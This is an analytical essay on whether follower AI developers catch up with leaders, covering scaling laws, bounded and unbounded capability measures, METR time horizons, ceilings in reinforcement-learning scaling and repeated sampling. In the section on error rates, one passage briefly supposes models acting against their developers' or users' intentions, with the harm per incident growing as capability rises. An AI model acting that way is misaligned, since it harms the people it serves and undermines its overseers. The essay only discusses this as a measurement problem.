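Most people use AI models without ever training one, so Gundlach and colleagues also compare the best existing model with the best one a user can run for one cent per million tokens. They assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the published trends they considered, so the same money runs a model that is effectively nine times larger each year.

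The Chinchilla results imply that developers should increase training data in proportion to model size, so a model nine times larger needs nine times the data and 81 times the compute to train. The user's model therefore improves as if its training compute were growing 81-fold a year, even without counting better training algorithms, while the leader's effective compute grows only 14-fold. Eventually the user can afford to run the leader's best model, and the gap is then exactly zero.

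This convergence is much faster than in the training version, and it doesn't need a ceiling. The ratio of effective compute itself shrinks almost sixfold a year, so the gap would close under logarithmic returns too. But the follower here is a customer, who needs someone willing to sell the best model or a close copy. A rival developer gains nothing from this unless it can copy the leader's model.

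More recent prices support part of the argument but undermine the rest. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines the prices of models with the number of tokens they used on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, which is consistent with the assumed ninefold. If the cost fell only fivefold, though, the user's model would improve as if its compute were growing just 25-fold a year, and the ratio to the leader would shrink less than twofold. The cost of running the best models also rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. The meek-user calculation ties the cost of a token to the model's size but leaves out how many tokens an answer takes. A user with a constant budget per task can therefore buy last year's performance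 more and more cheaply, but the newest models become harder to afford.

### From loss to exam questions

Gundlach and colleagues also convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from law to religion. They estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to score, and applied the curve to the leader and the follower. The two scores start close together, move far apart and then converge, as in the example at the start of this section.

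The curve levels off at 80% because no model in the paper's data scored higher. For tasks that require several correct answers in a row, the paper models success as the score for one answer raised to the power of the number of answers, so the highest possible result is 64% for two answers and 33% for five. As the number of answers grows, the leader's advantage lasts longer, but its maximum gets smaller. The paper attributes the smaller maximum to the 80% ceiling.

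With a ceiling of 100%, requiring several correct answers in a row can instead increase the largest gap between leader and follower. In the logistic example, requiring five raises it from 24 points to 32. After the thousandfold efficiency gain, the leader gets five in a row 78% of the time and the follower 53%, a gap of 25 points, compared with 7 on single questions. Narrowing the five-answer gap to 7 points takes a further 50-fold gain, or about three years at the assumed rates. Both measures have ceilings and both gaps close eventually, but anyone who looked only at single questions would conclude too early that the follower had caught up.

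### A fixed body of human text

Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence as models approaching a fixed target, the distribution of human text. Predicting that text takes a limited number of abilities. Larger models master the rarer ones first, but the rarer an ability is, the less it improves average predictions, and smaller models master the same abilities later.

Developers can change what models are trained to do. They now train models by rewarding them for solving problems, and on text that other models have written. A leader can use its compute to produce training material that followers don't have, so that their models no longer follow the same loss curve. The paper says it is uncertain whether its model holds in such cases, because these methods change what AI systems learn and not only how well they learn it. This limits the argument considerably. An irreducible loss of 1.7 restricts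 how well a model can predict what people will write next, but not how good a program or proof it can produce. A perfect predictor of human text would also reproduce human mistakes.

The model also gives both developers the same algorithmic gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the same research group, casts doubt on this. It estimates that for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over about a decade, less than hardware did. That is roughly 1.35-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the model. If the follower's algorithms improved at the slower rate and the leader's at the model's rate, the gap would peak at 0.41 instead of 0.20 and would still be 0.30 in year ten. This is a harsh test, since the $1,000 follower starts with ten thousand times as many operations as those runs. Fogelson and colleagues reply that gains which favour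 large runs act like faster growth in the leader's spending, and that the follower still converges in the long run as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether. However, convergence may take much longer.

### Small differences in loss

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Gundlach and colleagues mention arithmetic. Only a few tokens in ordinary text require it, but a model has to learn it properly to predict them. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and one model gives the right answer a probability of 90% while another gives it 10%. Their losses differ by 2.2 on those tokens, but by only 0.002 when averaged over all tokens. The gap in year ten of the Meek Models calculation is 40 times that average difference.

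Gundlach and colleagues also interpret a loss gap by how many tokens of human text an ideal observer, who can see the probabilities both models assign, would need to identify the better model with a 5% chance of error. This number is about 2.65 divided by the gap. They emphasise that it rises as the models converge, but it starts very low. The observer needs about 13 tokens at the gap's peak, 30 (a sentence or two) in year ten and 220 in year 20. A human reader would need more text, but a passage on a specialised subject could reveal the difference sooner.

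Small differences in accuracy also accumulate over long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake. If every step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects itself, the number is ln(0.5) / ln(p). Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases it from 69 steps to 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets the model complete a task ten times as long.

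They tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of common words, each paired with a number. In every turn it was given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't appear to diminish, although no family had more than four sizes to compare.

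The simple formula didn't hold exactly. Models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes led them to make more. Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. On a test of single additions, the two would probably have scored the same.

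### Adversarial settings

Gundlach and colleagues point out that competing AI systems have an incentive to look for positions that their opponents handle poorly. Such positions may be so rare in ordinary text that they hardly affect the average loss, but the stronger system can steer towards them repeatedly. Small differences in performance can also decide who wins, as in a running race. A leader whose compute keeps growing exponentially might therefore keep increasing its advantage over rivals in direct competition even while the gap in loss is closing.

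The paper adds that diminishing returns may reappear once both sides approach perfect play. How soon that happens depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, any competent player can force a draw, so extra compute doesn't help. In trading or cyber conflict, opponents keep changing what they do, so there may be no perfect play to approach.

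## Which measures of capability converge, and which keep the leader ahead?

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson and colleagues, who include the Meek Models researchers, extend the convergence argument from prediction loss to any measure of capability. On a converging measure, which they call "meek", the gap between leader and follower shrinks to zero even when the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. The gap on a non-converging measure, which they call "mighty", may widen forever or stay constant.

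The definition concerns the curve P that relates performance to effective compute. It requires the curve to be smooth and never to fall as compute rises, which is a mild condition, since a developer whose bigger model turned out worse could keep using the smaller one. Suppose both developers start with effective compute C₀, and each year the leader's grows by a factor b and the follower's by a smaller factor a, which is still above 1. The measure converges if

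P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

for every such a, b and C₀. In their worked example, a is 3.8 and b is 11.4, slightly less than the 3.9 and 14 of the Meek Models paper.

### Why every bounded measure converges

Let M be the lowest level that the measure never exceeds, such as 100% on a test. Some amount of compute must bring a model to within 0.1 points of M, because otherwise the measure would never exceed M − 0.1 and M would not be the lowest such level. The leader passes that amount first, and the follower passes it later because its effective compute also grows without limit. From then on both scores lie between M − 0.1 and M, so they can't differ by more than 0.1 points. The same reasoning works for any smaller margin, so the gap shrinks to zero.

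The proof holds however large the compute ratio is and however quickly it grows, but it applies only if both developers are on the same curve. If private data or methods took the leader towards 100% while the follower's approach levelled off at 90%, the gap would settle at 10 points. The theorem also doesn't specify when convergence would happen, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that it may take a long time.

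### Convergence without a ceiling

A measure with no ceiling can converge too, if its returns diminish quickly enough. How quickly depends on what happens to the compute ratio.

With a fixed ratio R, the leader always has R times the follower's effective compute C, so

gap = P(R × C) − P(C)

The gap between leader and follower is what the follower would gain by multiplying its compute by R, the ratio of the leader's compute to its own. Under logarithmic returns, this gain stays the same as compute grows, so the gap is constant. If returns diminish faster than that and the gain shrinks towards zero, the follower catches up, whether or not the measure has a maximum.

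For example, a score might rise by 10 points each time the number of digits in the compute figure doubles. The base-10 logarithm of a number is roughly its count of digits, so this score is 10 × log₂(log₁₀ C), a version of log log C. It has no ceiling, because every doubling of the digits adds 10 points. A follower with 10²⁰ operations scores 43.2 and a leader with 10²¹ scores 43.9. When they have 10⁴⁰ and 10⁴¹, they score 53.2 and 53.6. The gap has halved from 0.7 points to less than 0.4, because one extra digit adds proportionally less to forty digits than to twenty. But if effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year for both developers, halving the gap takes 19 years.

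The result changes if the leader's spending grows exponentially faster. If both developers start at 10²⁰ and compute grows 3.8-fold a year for the follower and 11.4-fold for the leader, the follower's compute figure gains 0.58 digits a year and the leader's gains 1.06. In the long run the leader's figure has about 1.8 times as many digits, and on this score that ratio always corresponds to a gap of nearly 9 points. The gap therefore never closes, and it grows from 2.4 points after ten years to 5.7 after fifty.

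The same calculation in symbols shows why log log C is the boundary. The ratio of the two logarithms is

ln C_leader / ln C_follower = (t ln b + ln C₀) / (t ln a + ln C₀) → ln b / ln a

Taking a second logarithm turns this constant ratio into a constant difference. An unbounded measure therefore converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) / log log C falls to zero. Fogelson and colleagues prove this for curves whose slope against log log C eventually moves in only one direction. Their proof doesn't cover measures that alternate forever between flat stretches and jumps.

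| How the measure grows with compute | Ceiling? | Gap with a fixed compute ratio | Gap when the leader's compute grows exponentially faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − C^(−α) | Yes | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| log log log C | No | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| log log C | No | Vanishes | Approaches a constant |
| Square root of log C | No | Vanishes | Widens |
| log C | No | Constant | Widens |
| C^α | No | Widens | Widens |

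On a measure that grows like the square root of log C, a rival laboratory that always has a tenth of the leader's compute would eventually catch up, while a developer on a constant budget would keep falling further behind. Whether followers catch up on a given test can therefore depend on whether their compute grows with the leader's.

The last column doesn't depend on exponential growth. Fogelson and colleagues prove that measures fall into the same two classes if compute grows only as a power of time, although convergence takes longer. For example, the follower's compute could grow as the square of the number of years and the leader's as the cube. They leave open what happens if compute grows much more slowly.

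It is very hard to tell from real data which row a capability belongs in. Between 10²⁰ and 10²⁶ operations, the digit-doubling score rises by 3.8 points, and a straight line between its endpoints is off by only 0.12 points at the midpoint. A few noisy benchmark results could not distinguish this curve from a logarithm, although the two have different long-run consequences. Neither can results from the twelve Llama models that Ho and colleagues used to estimate the slope of their capability scale. The theorems are more useful when a measure's shape follows from how people construct it, and in those cases the choice of measure can determine whether followers catch up.

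### Accuracy and the error rate

Accuracy on a test can't exceed 100%, so it converges. The error rate ε is the share of wrong answers, and the logarithm of 1/ε has no maximum. Engineers count this logarithm in "nines", where 99% accuracy is two nines and 99.9% is three.

Fogelson and colleagues derive the connection to compute from prediction loss. Let L be the reducible loss per token, and ignore the irreducible part. The model then gives the right token a probability of about e^(−L). If an answer takes T tokens and the model gets each right or wrong independently, the chance that all are right is e^(−LT). When LT is small, the error rate is close to LT. Since L falls as a power of compute, A × C^(−α), so does the error rate, and

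ln(1/ε) ≈ α ln C − ln(AT)

With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute always makes about 1.43 times as many errors. When the leader's error rate is 10%, the follower's is 14.3%, and when the leader's falls to 0.1%, the follower's falls to 0.143%. The accuracy gap shrinks from 4.3 percentage points to 0.043, but the gap on a logarithmic scale of error rates stays the same. If the leader's spending on compute triples each year while the follower's stays flat, the ratio of their error rates rises by about 19% a year.

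Which measure matters depends on how much the errors cost. If the leader's model has an error rate of 0.1%, a shop that uses it to answer 1,000 emails a day would get one wrong answer daily, compared with between one and two from the follower's model. Few shops would pay much for the difference. But if a customer's workload grows as fast as error rates fall, the number of mistakes stays the same, and so does the number the better model would avoid.

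The damage from each error can grow as well. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. A test of how often this happens can only range from 0 to 100%, but more capable models can do more harm each time. If the frequency halved every year while the harm per incident tripled, expected harm would grow by half every year even as test results improved.

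### Win rate and playing strength

Games offer a similar pair of measures. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength γ, and player i beats player j with probability

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A player whose strength, γ, is three times its opponent's wins three games in four. The Elo rating used in chess puts strength on a logarithmic scale (400 × log₁₀ γ plus a constant), so equal differences in rating correspond to equal ratios of strength. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of Hex, Pentago, Connect Four, chess and Go in which Elo rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, which means that γ grew roughly as a power of compute.

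Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 200 Elo points, and the leader has ten times the follower's compute. Against a fixed opponent as strong as the leader is at the start, the leader initially wins 50% of games and the follower 24%. After efficiency gains have multiplied everyone's compute by 10,000, the leader wins 99% and the follower 97%. Their win rates against that opponent have almost converged, but the leader is still 200 points ahead and wins 76% of its games against the follower.

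If the leader's spending grows faster than the follower's, the leader's rating advantage widens and its head-to-head win rate approaches 100%. A customer who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from the strongest engine, because a cheap smartphone can already defeat the world chess champion. The leader's advantage lasts where opponents also improve or where only the top rank earns a reward. It also requires that strength can keep rising, and in some games draws and perfect play can prevent that.

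### Success per step and length of task

Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the leader's model and a cheap one eventually look alike to this engineer. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task at an acceptable risk of failure, and continues to notice a difference between the models.

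The step calculation by Sinha and colleagues connects the two measures, and it works for any success rate q, not only 50%. If steps fail independently with probability ε and any failure ruins the task, then q = (1 − ε)ⁿ for a task of n steps. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. A model that fails on one step in 1,000 can manage about 690 steps with a 50% chance of success, but only about 10 with a 99% chance. The required reliability changes the length enormously, but at any fixed reliability, halving the error rate doubles the length.

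Success per step therefore converges, but task length doesn't. If ε falls as a power of compute, n rises as a power of compute, which is the case in the last row of the table above. The gap in steps between leader and follower then keeps growing, even if the ratio of their compute stays fixed.

The argument explains the shape of the trend better than its speed. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute under the Chinchilla exponent. A leader whose effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year would therefore need about 22 months to halve its error rate and double its task length. METR measured a doubling time of seven months or less. Errors on these tasks must be falling much faster than prediction loss alone would imply, or models must be getting better at correcting them.

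### The time-horizon example

Fogelson and colleagues project METR's time horizons to 2040 to show how far the two kinds of measure can separate. The leader and follower both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023. The leader's 50% horizon doubles every seven months and passes one hour in early 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The follower has a constant budget and gets only shared efficiency gains, so it retraces the leader's path at about 55% of the speed (ln 3.8 / ln 11.4 ≈ 0.55). The chance of success at other task lengths follows from METR's finding that the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon.

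These constants give the following results, with each year meaning its start:

| Date | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Ratio | Gap on one-hour tasks | Gap on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 6.7 hours | 1 hour | 7 | 34 points | 38 points |
| 2030 | 318 hours | 8.3 hours | 38 | 13 points | 32 points |
| 2035 | 121,000 hours | 217 hours | 560 | 1 point | 3 points |
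| 2040 | 46 million hours | 5,700 hours | 8,100 | 0.06 points | 0.2 points |

On one-hour tasks, the gap is widest in about October 2026 and nearly disappears by 2035. Over the same years, the ratio between the horizons grows from 7 to 560, even though both results come from the same two models and the same curve. The gap lasts longer on longer tasks. On four-hour tasks, it peaks at 47 points in early 2028.

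The 2040 figures are not forecasts, and Fogelson and colleagues don't present them that way. A task of 46 million hours would take one person about 23,000 working years, which is too long to test a model on. The 2030 row is easier to interpret. By then the follower can do a day's work unaided, which the leader could do in December 2026 on the same trend. The follower also completes 86% of one-hour tasks, compared with 99% for the leader.

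The follower here again has a budget that never grows. A rival with a fixed tenth of the leader's compute would do much better. Under the example's assumptions, its horizon would always be about a third of the leader's, or 104 hours in 2030, and it would trail by only 1 point on one-hour tasks.

### Checking the doubling time

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) noted there that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, from 2023 onwards. The latest estimate, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months. The example's horizon of about 8 hours for the leader in December 2026 is already out of date, because leading models were by then completing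 tasks about a working week long.

Changing only the doubling time gives these results for 2030:

| Doubling time | Ratio of horizons | Gap on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 38 | 13 points |
| 4.3 months | 380 | 5 points |
| 3.6 months | 1,200 | 3 points |

With faster progress, the developers reach similar performance on short tasks sooner, but the gap between the lengths of task they can complete grows wider. The last row is rough because the example applies the 3.6-month rate to the whole period from 2023, though that rate describes only recent models.

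METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would largely cancel out in the ratio between the leader's and follower's horizons, but it would still affect the gap in hours and the success rate on a one-hour task.

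At the top of the range, even the ratio becomes hard to measure, because any set of tasks has a longest one even though task length has no maximum. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

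The horizons may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If the discrepancy were the same for every model, the leader's relative advantage would be unchanged. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. The leader's advantage on everyday research tasks may therefore grow more slowly than the benchmark trend suggests.

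### Do steps fail independently?

The step formula assumes that every step carries the same risk and no mistake can be undone. Some data fit this well. Toby Ord found in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work explained METR's early results, which would give each model a half-life. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) makes the same assumption about a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and reports that real models come close to it.

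Experiments with long chains of steps give conflicting results. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on sequences of requests to other software. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately. If failures were independent, it would succeed on about 35% of chains of 20 subtasks, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later subtasks depend on, so harmless early mistakes don't count.

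*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, reports that success falls faster on longer tasks than it would if each part of a task succeeded or failed independently. Its averages hardly support this as a general rule. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B fits the claim: it completed 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2% of those. Across all ten models, however, success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, which is higher than the 34% that independence predicts (76.3% to the fourth power). Averaging over unequal models accounts for some of that difference.

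Two mechanisms could pull in these opposite directions. Mistakes can lead to more mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs in which an agent that had just departed from the usual sequence of actions was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it on the next action. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If a model fails on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of its failures, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its 50% horizon rises from 69 to 693 steps with no improvement in accuracy per step.

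METR's tasks are a demanding case for the formula because METR excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). In METR's original data the ratio is about five, which means success falls off more gradually with length than a single constant risk would predict. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

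Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this doesn't follow. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half have a half-life of one hour, each with a constant risk of failure. A model then succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks, with most of the four-hour successes coming from the easier kind. A single constant risk would predict only 26% for the four-hour tasks, so someone who assumed one might wrongly conclude that the risk had declined.

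Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. If each task has its own constant risk of failure per minute, succeeding twice in a row on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task with the same risk per minute. The horizon for succeeding twice should then be half the ordinary horizon. It should be less than half if the risk falls during a task, and more than half if it rises.

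Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no clear sign of falling risk in any model. In the older of two data releases, the results pointed to rising risk for the five leading models, including GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3. The newer release is ambiguous because nine of its ten leading models showed rising risk when all tasks counted, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The pattern may also arise because the difficulty of a task for a model grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to test models on the same task cut to several lengths to tell the two explanations apart.

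Whether the risk rises or falls during a task matters little for the comparison between leader and follower. Suppose the accumulated risk after n steps is (n/s)ᵏ, where k is above 1 if the risk rises during the task and s is larger for better models. The horizon at success rate q is then s × (−ln q)^(1/k). k determines how far apart the 50% and 99% horizons are, but for a given k, doubling s doubles the horizon at every success rate. As long as k is similar across models, dependence between steps doesn't make task length converge.

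A minimum error rate would limit the length of tasks that models can complete. If no amount of compute could bring lasting errors below one in 1,000 steps, the 50% horizon could never exceed 693 steps, and followers would eventually reach that limit too. Task length can grow without limit only if models can keep making fewer errors or repairing more of them.

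## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning run into ceilings?

The Meek Models argument concerns models that predict human text, but much of the recent progress in AI has come from two other uses of compute. One is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. The other is to use more compute on each answer after training, by having the model reason for longer or try several times.

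The irreducible loss of human text doesn't limit reinforcement learning (RL) or longer reasoning. RL also differs in its feedback: in text pretraining every token comes with a right answer, whereas in RL a model may write thousands of tokens about a maths problem and receive a single mark for the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay by Toby Ord, argues that the differences between pretraining and RL will change how further scaling proceeds.

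RL also started from a small base. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. From that level, multiplying RL compute by ten raises total training compute by only a third, but the next tenfold increase more than triples the total. Rapid early gains from RL are therefore weak evidence about what happens once RL uses most of the training compute.

### A curve with an upper limit

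The largest public study of the question is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who did much of the work at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on maths problems and, every 100 steps, measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted this curve to the pass rate R and the compute C:

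R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The pass rate starts at R₀ and approaches A, the upper limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half. By this fit, A is 0.645, so this model and training recipe would still fail on about 35% of attempts with unlimited compute.

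On such a curve, followers catch up much faster than they do on prediction loss. Near the limit, the distance still to go shrinks in proportion to C^(−B). With the fitted B of 1.7, ten times the compute removes 98% of that distance. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, ten times the compute removes only 30% of the reducible loss. The next table applies the formula to a leader with ten times the follower's RL compute, when both use the same base model and recipe:

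| Leader's compute ÷ C_mid | Leader's share of the possible gain | Follower's share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 48 points |
| 3.2 | 88% | 12% | 75 points |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 48 points |
| 100 | 99.96% | 98% | 2 points |

The sigmoid formula assumes that a limit exists, and the fitting procedure only allowed limits (A) between 0.45 and 0.80, so the fitted limit alone is weak evidence of a ceiling. The successful prediction is better evidence. Fitted to the first half of the run, the sigmoid put the limit at 0.645 with or without the earliest data, and the real curve flattened near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same half put the limit at 1.0, or at 0.74 without the earliest data.

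### Which choices move the limit

The ceiling, A, depends on the particular combination of model, data and training method. Khatri and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the numerical precision of the model's last layer. The chips that generate answers and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to this mismatch. More precise arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of the final recipe differed by only about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

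Replacing the loss function, the formula that turns scores into changes to the model, also raised the limit considerably. So did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 and training on larger batches of problems, although both gave worse results at first. A larger base model had a much higher limit, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

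Other choices mainly changed how quickly a model approached its limit. They included how the method averages the loss over answers, how it rescales the marks, and whether the chips that generate answers wait for those that update the model.

Whether a given change moves the ceiling or only affects efficiency seems to depend on what else is in the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling. In that recipe, even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists precision and loss design as choices that affect efficiency, and training data, the quality of the checker, context and architecture as choices that can move the ceiling.

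### A logarithm or a limit?

Later experiments have not settled which curve RL follows. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice, once on 48,000 maths problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both a sigmoid and a logarithm to the first 200 steps. Both curves fitted very well and were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then extended the runs to 350 steps, almost twice the compute. The maths run stayed closer to the logarithm, but the mixed run levelled off and the logarithm increasingly overestimated its scores.

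The base model and the method were the same, so a modest change in the training data was enough to change which curve seemed to fit. A doubling of compute is also a short range for judging the fit. Since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, a logarithmic curve must eventually stop fitting, and the experiments can only show whether it already has. The same is true of Meta's report that training scores for Muse Spark, a model released in April 2026, rose with the logarithm of RL steps.

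The choice of measure matters here as it did for text. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They calculated Elo ratings by comparing every pair of agents on the same levels and counting the higher score on each level as a win. The ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held when they extended training by up to a factor of 100. The agents' average game score, however, did not extrapolate reliably.

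At those slopes, an agent with ten times its rival's compute beats it on about four levels in five, however much compute both have. The advantage can last only while scores can still rise, and the largest Craftax agent was still at 54% of the maximum. Zheng and colleagues found irregularities beneath the overall trend in Craftax, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

Most evidence about the largest commercial runs comes from the companies themselves. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. On its Kimi site, Moonshot describes the model as the earlier K3 with substantially more compute spent on post-training, including RL across hundreds of domains, and says each increment of RL compute "delivers stable, predictable returns". On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. The company also reports 65.7% on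 Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

This suggests that a follower can still gain a good deal from more RL on an existing base model. It doesn't show how the returns change with scale, because a saturating curve can be as predictable as a logarithmic one. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the announcement gives no figures for compute or training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from more RL and how much from better RL.

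### What the base model contributes

If RL only makes a model more likely to use methods it already knows, pretraining determines how far RL can go. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) tested the connection between the two in chess, where the researchers could control the whole training process. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on records of human games, trained them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move of its solution was correct.

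Models with lower pretraining loss solved more chess puzzles after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during RL. The same pattern appeared in billion-parameter language models trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Most of the chess runs were too short to reveal an upper limit. For the one model size with enough data to estimate one, lower pretraining loss went with a higher limit.

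A leader's advantage in pretraining can grow during RL. Suppose the leader's base model gains 6 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute and the follower's gains 4. If both multiply their RL compute by 100, the gap widens by 4 points, even though the ratio of their RL compute stays the same.

RL seems to do more than reinforce what the base model usually does. On easy puzzles it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones it also brought out correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, though it reinforced some wrong moves too. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to 240 questions before and after RL. The trained model used fewer different strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that the base model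 could never have found these strategies.

### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to try repeatedly and keep an attempt that works. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. At the time, the best system limited to one attempt solved 43%.

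If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of solving any given fault, ten attempts would solve 82% of the faults and 250 would solve practically all. Coverage rose much more slowly because the faults differ greatly in difficulty. The model soon solves the easy ones, and each further tenfold increase in attempts lets it solve a harder group. Over many such groups, total coverage can look like a logarithm of the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rose almost in a straight line against that logarithm as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude.

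Between 1 and 250 attempts, coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose by about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. At that rate it would pass 100% after roughly 100,000 attempts, so growth must slow before then. It may slow much earlier if the model has no chance of solving some problems.

A weaker model can match a stronger one by making repeated attempts, but this takes more compute and works only where something can recognise a correct answer. Software tests and proof checkers can do this automatically. There may be no such check for a business plan or a medical diagnosis, so a good answer can go unnoticed among 249 bad ones.

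RL and repeated attempts partly substitute for each other. In many of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, especially in mathematics, RL raised the success rate on the first attempt but lowered coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%. A follower with a weaker RL recipe can therefore make up some of the difference with extra attempts, mainly on problems that its base model already solves occasionally.

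### What longer reasoning costs

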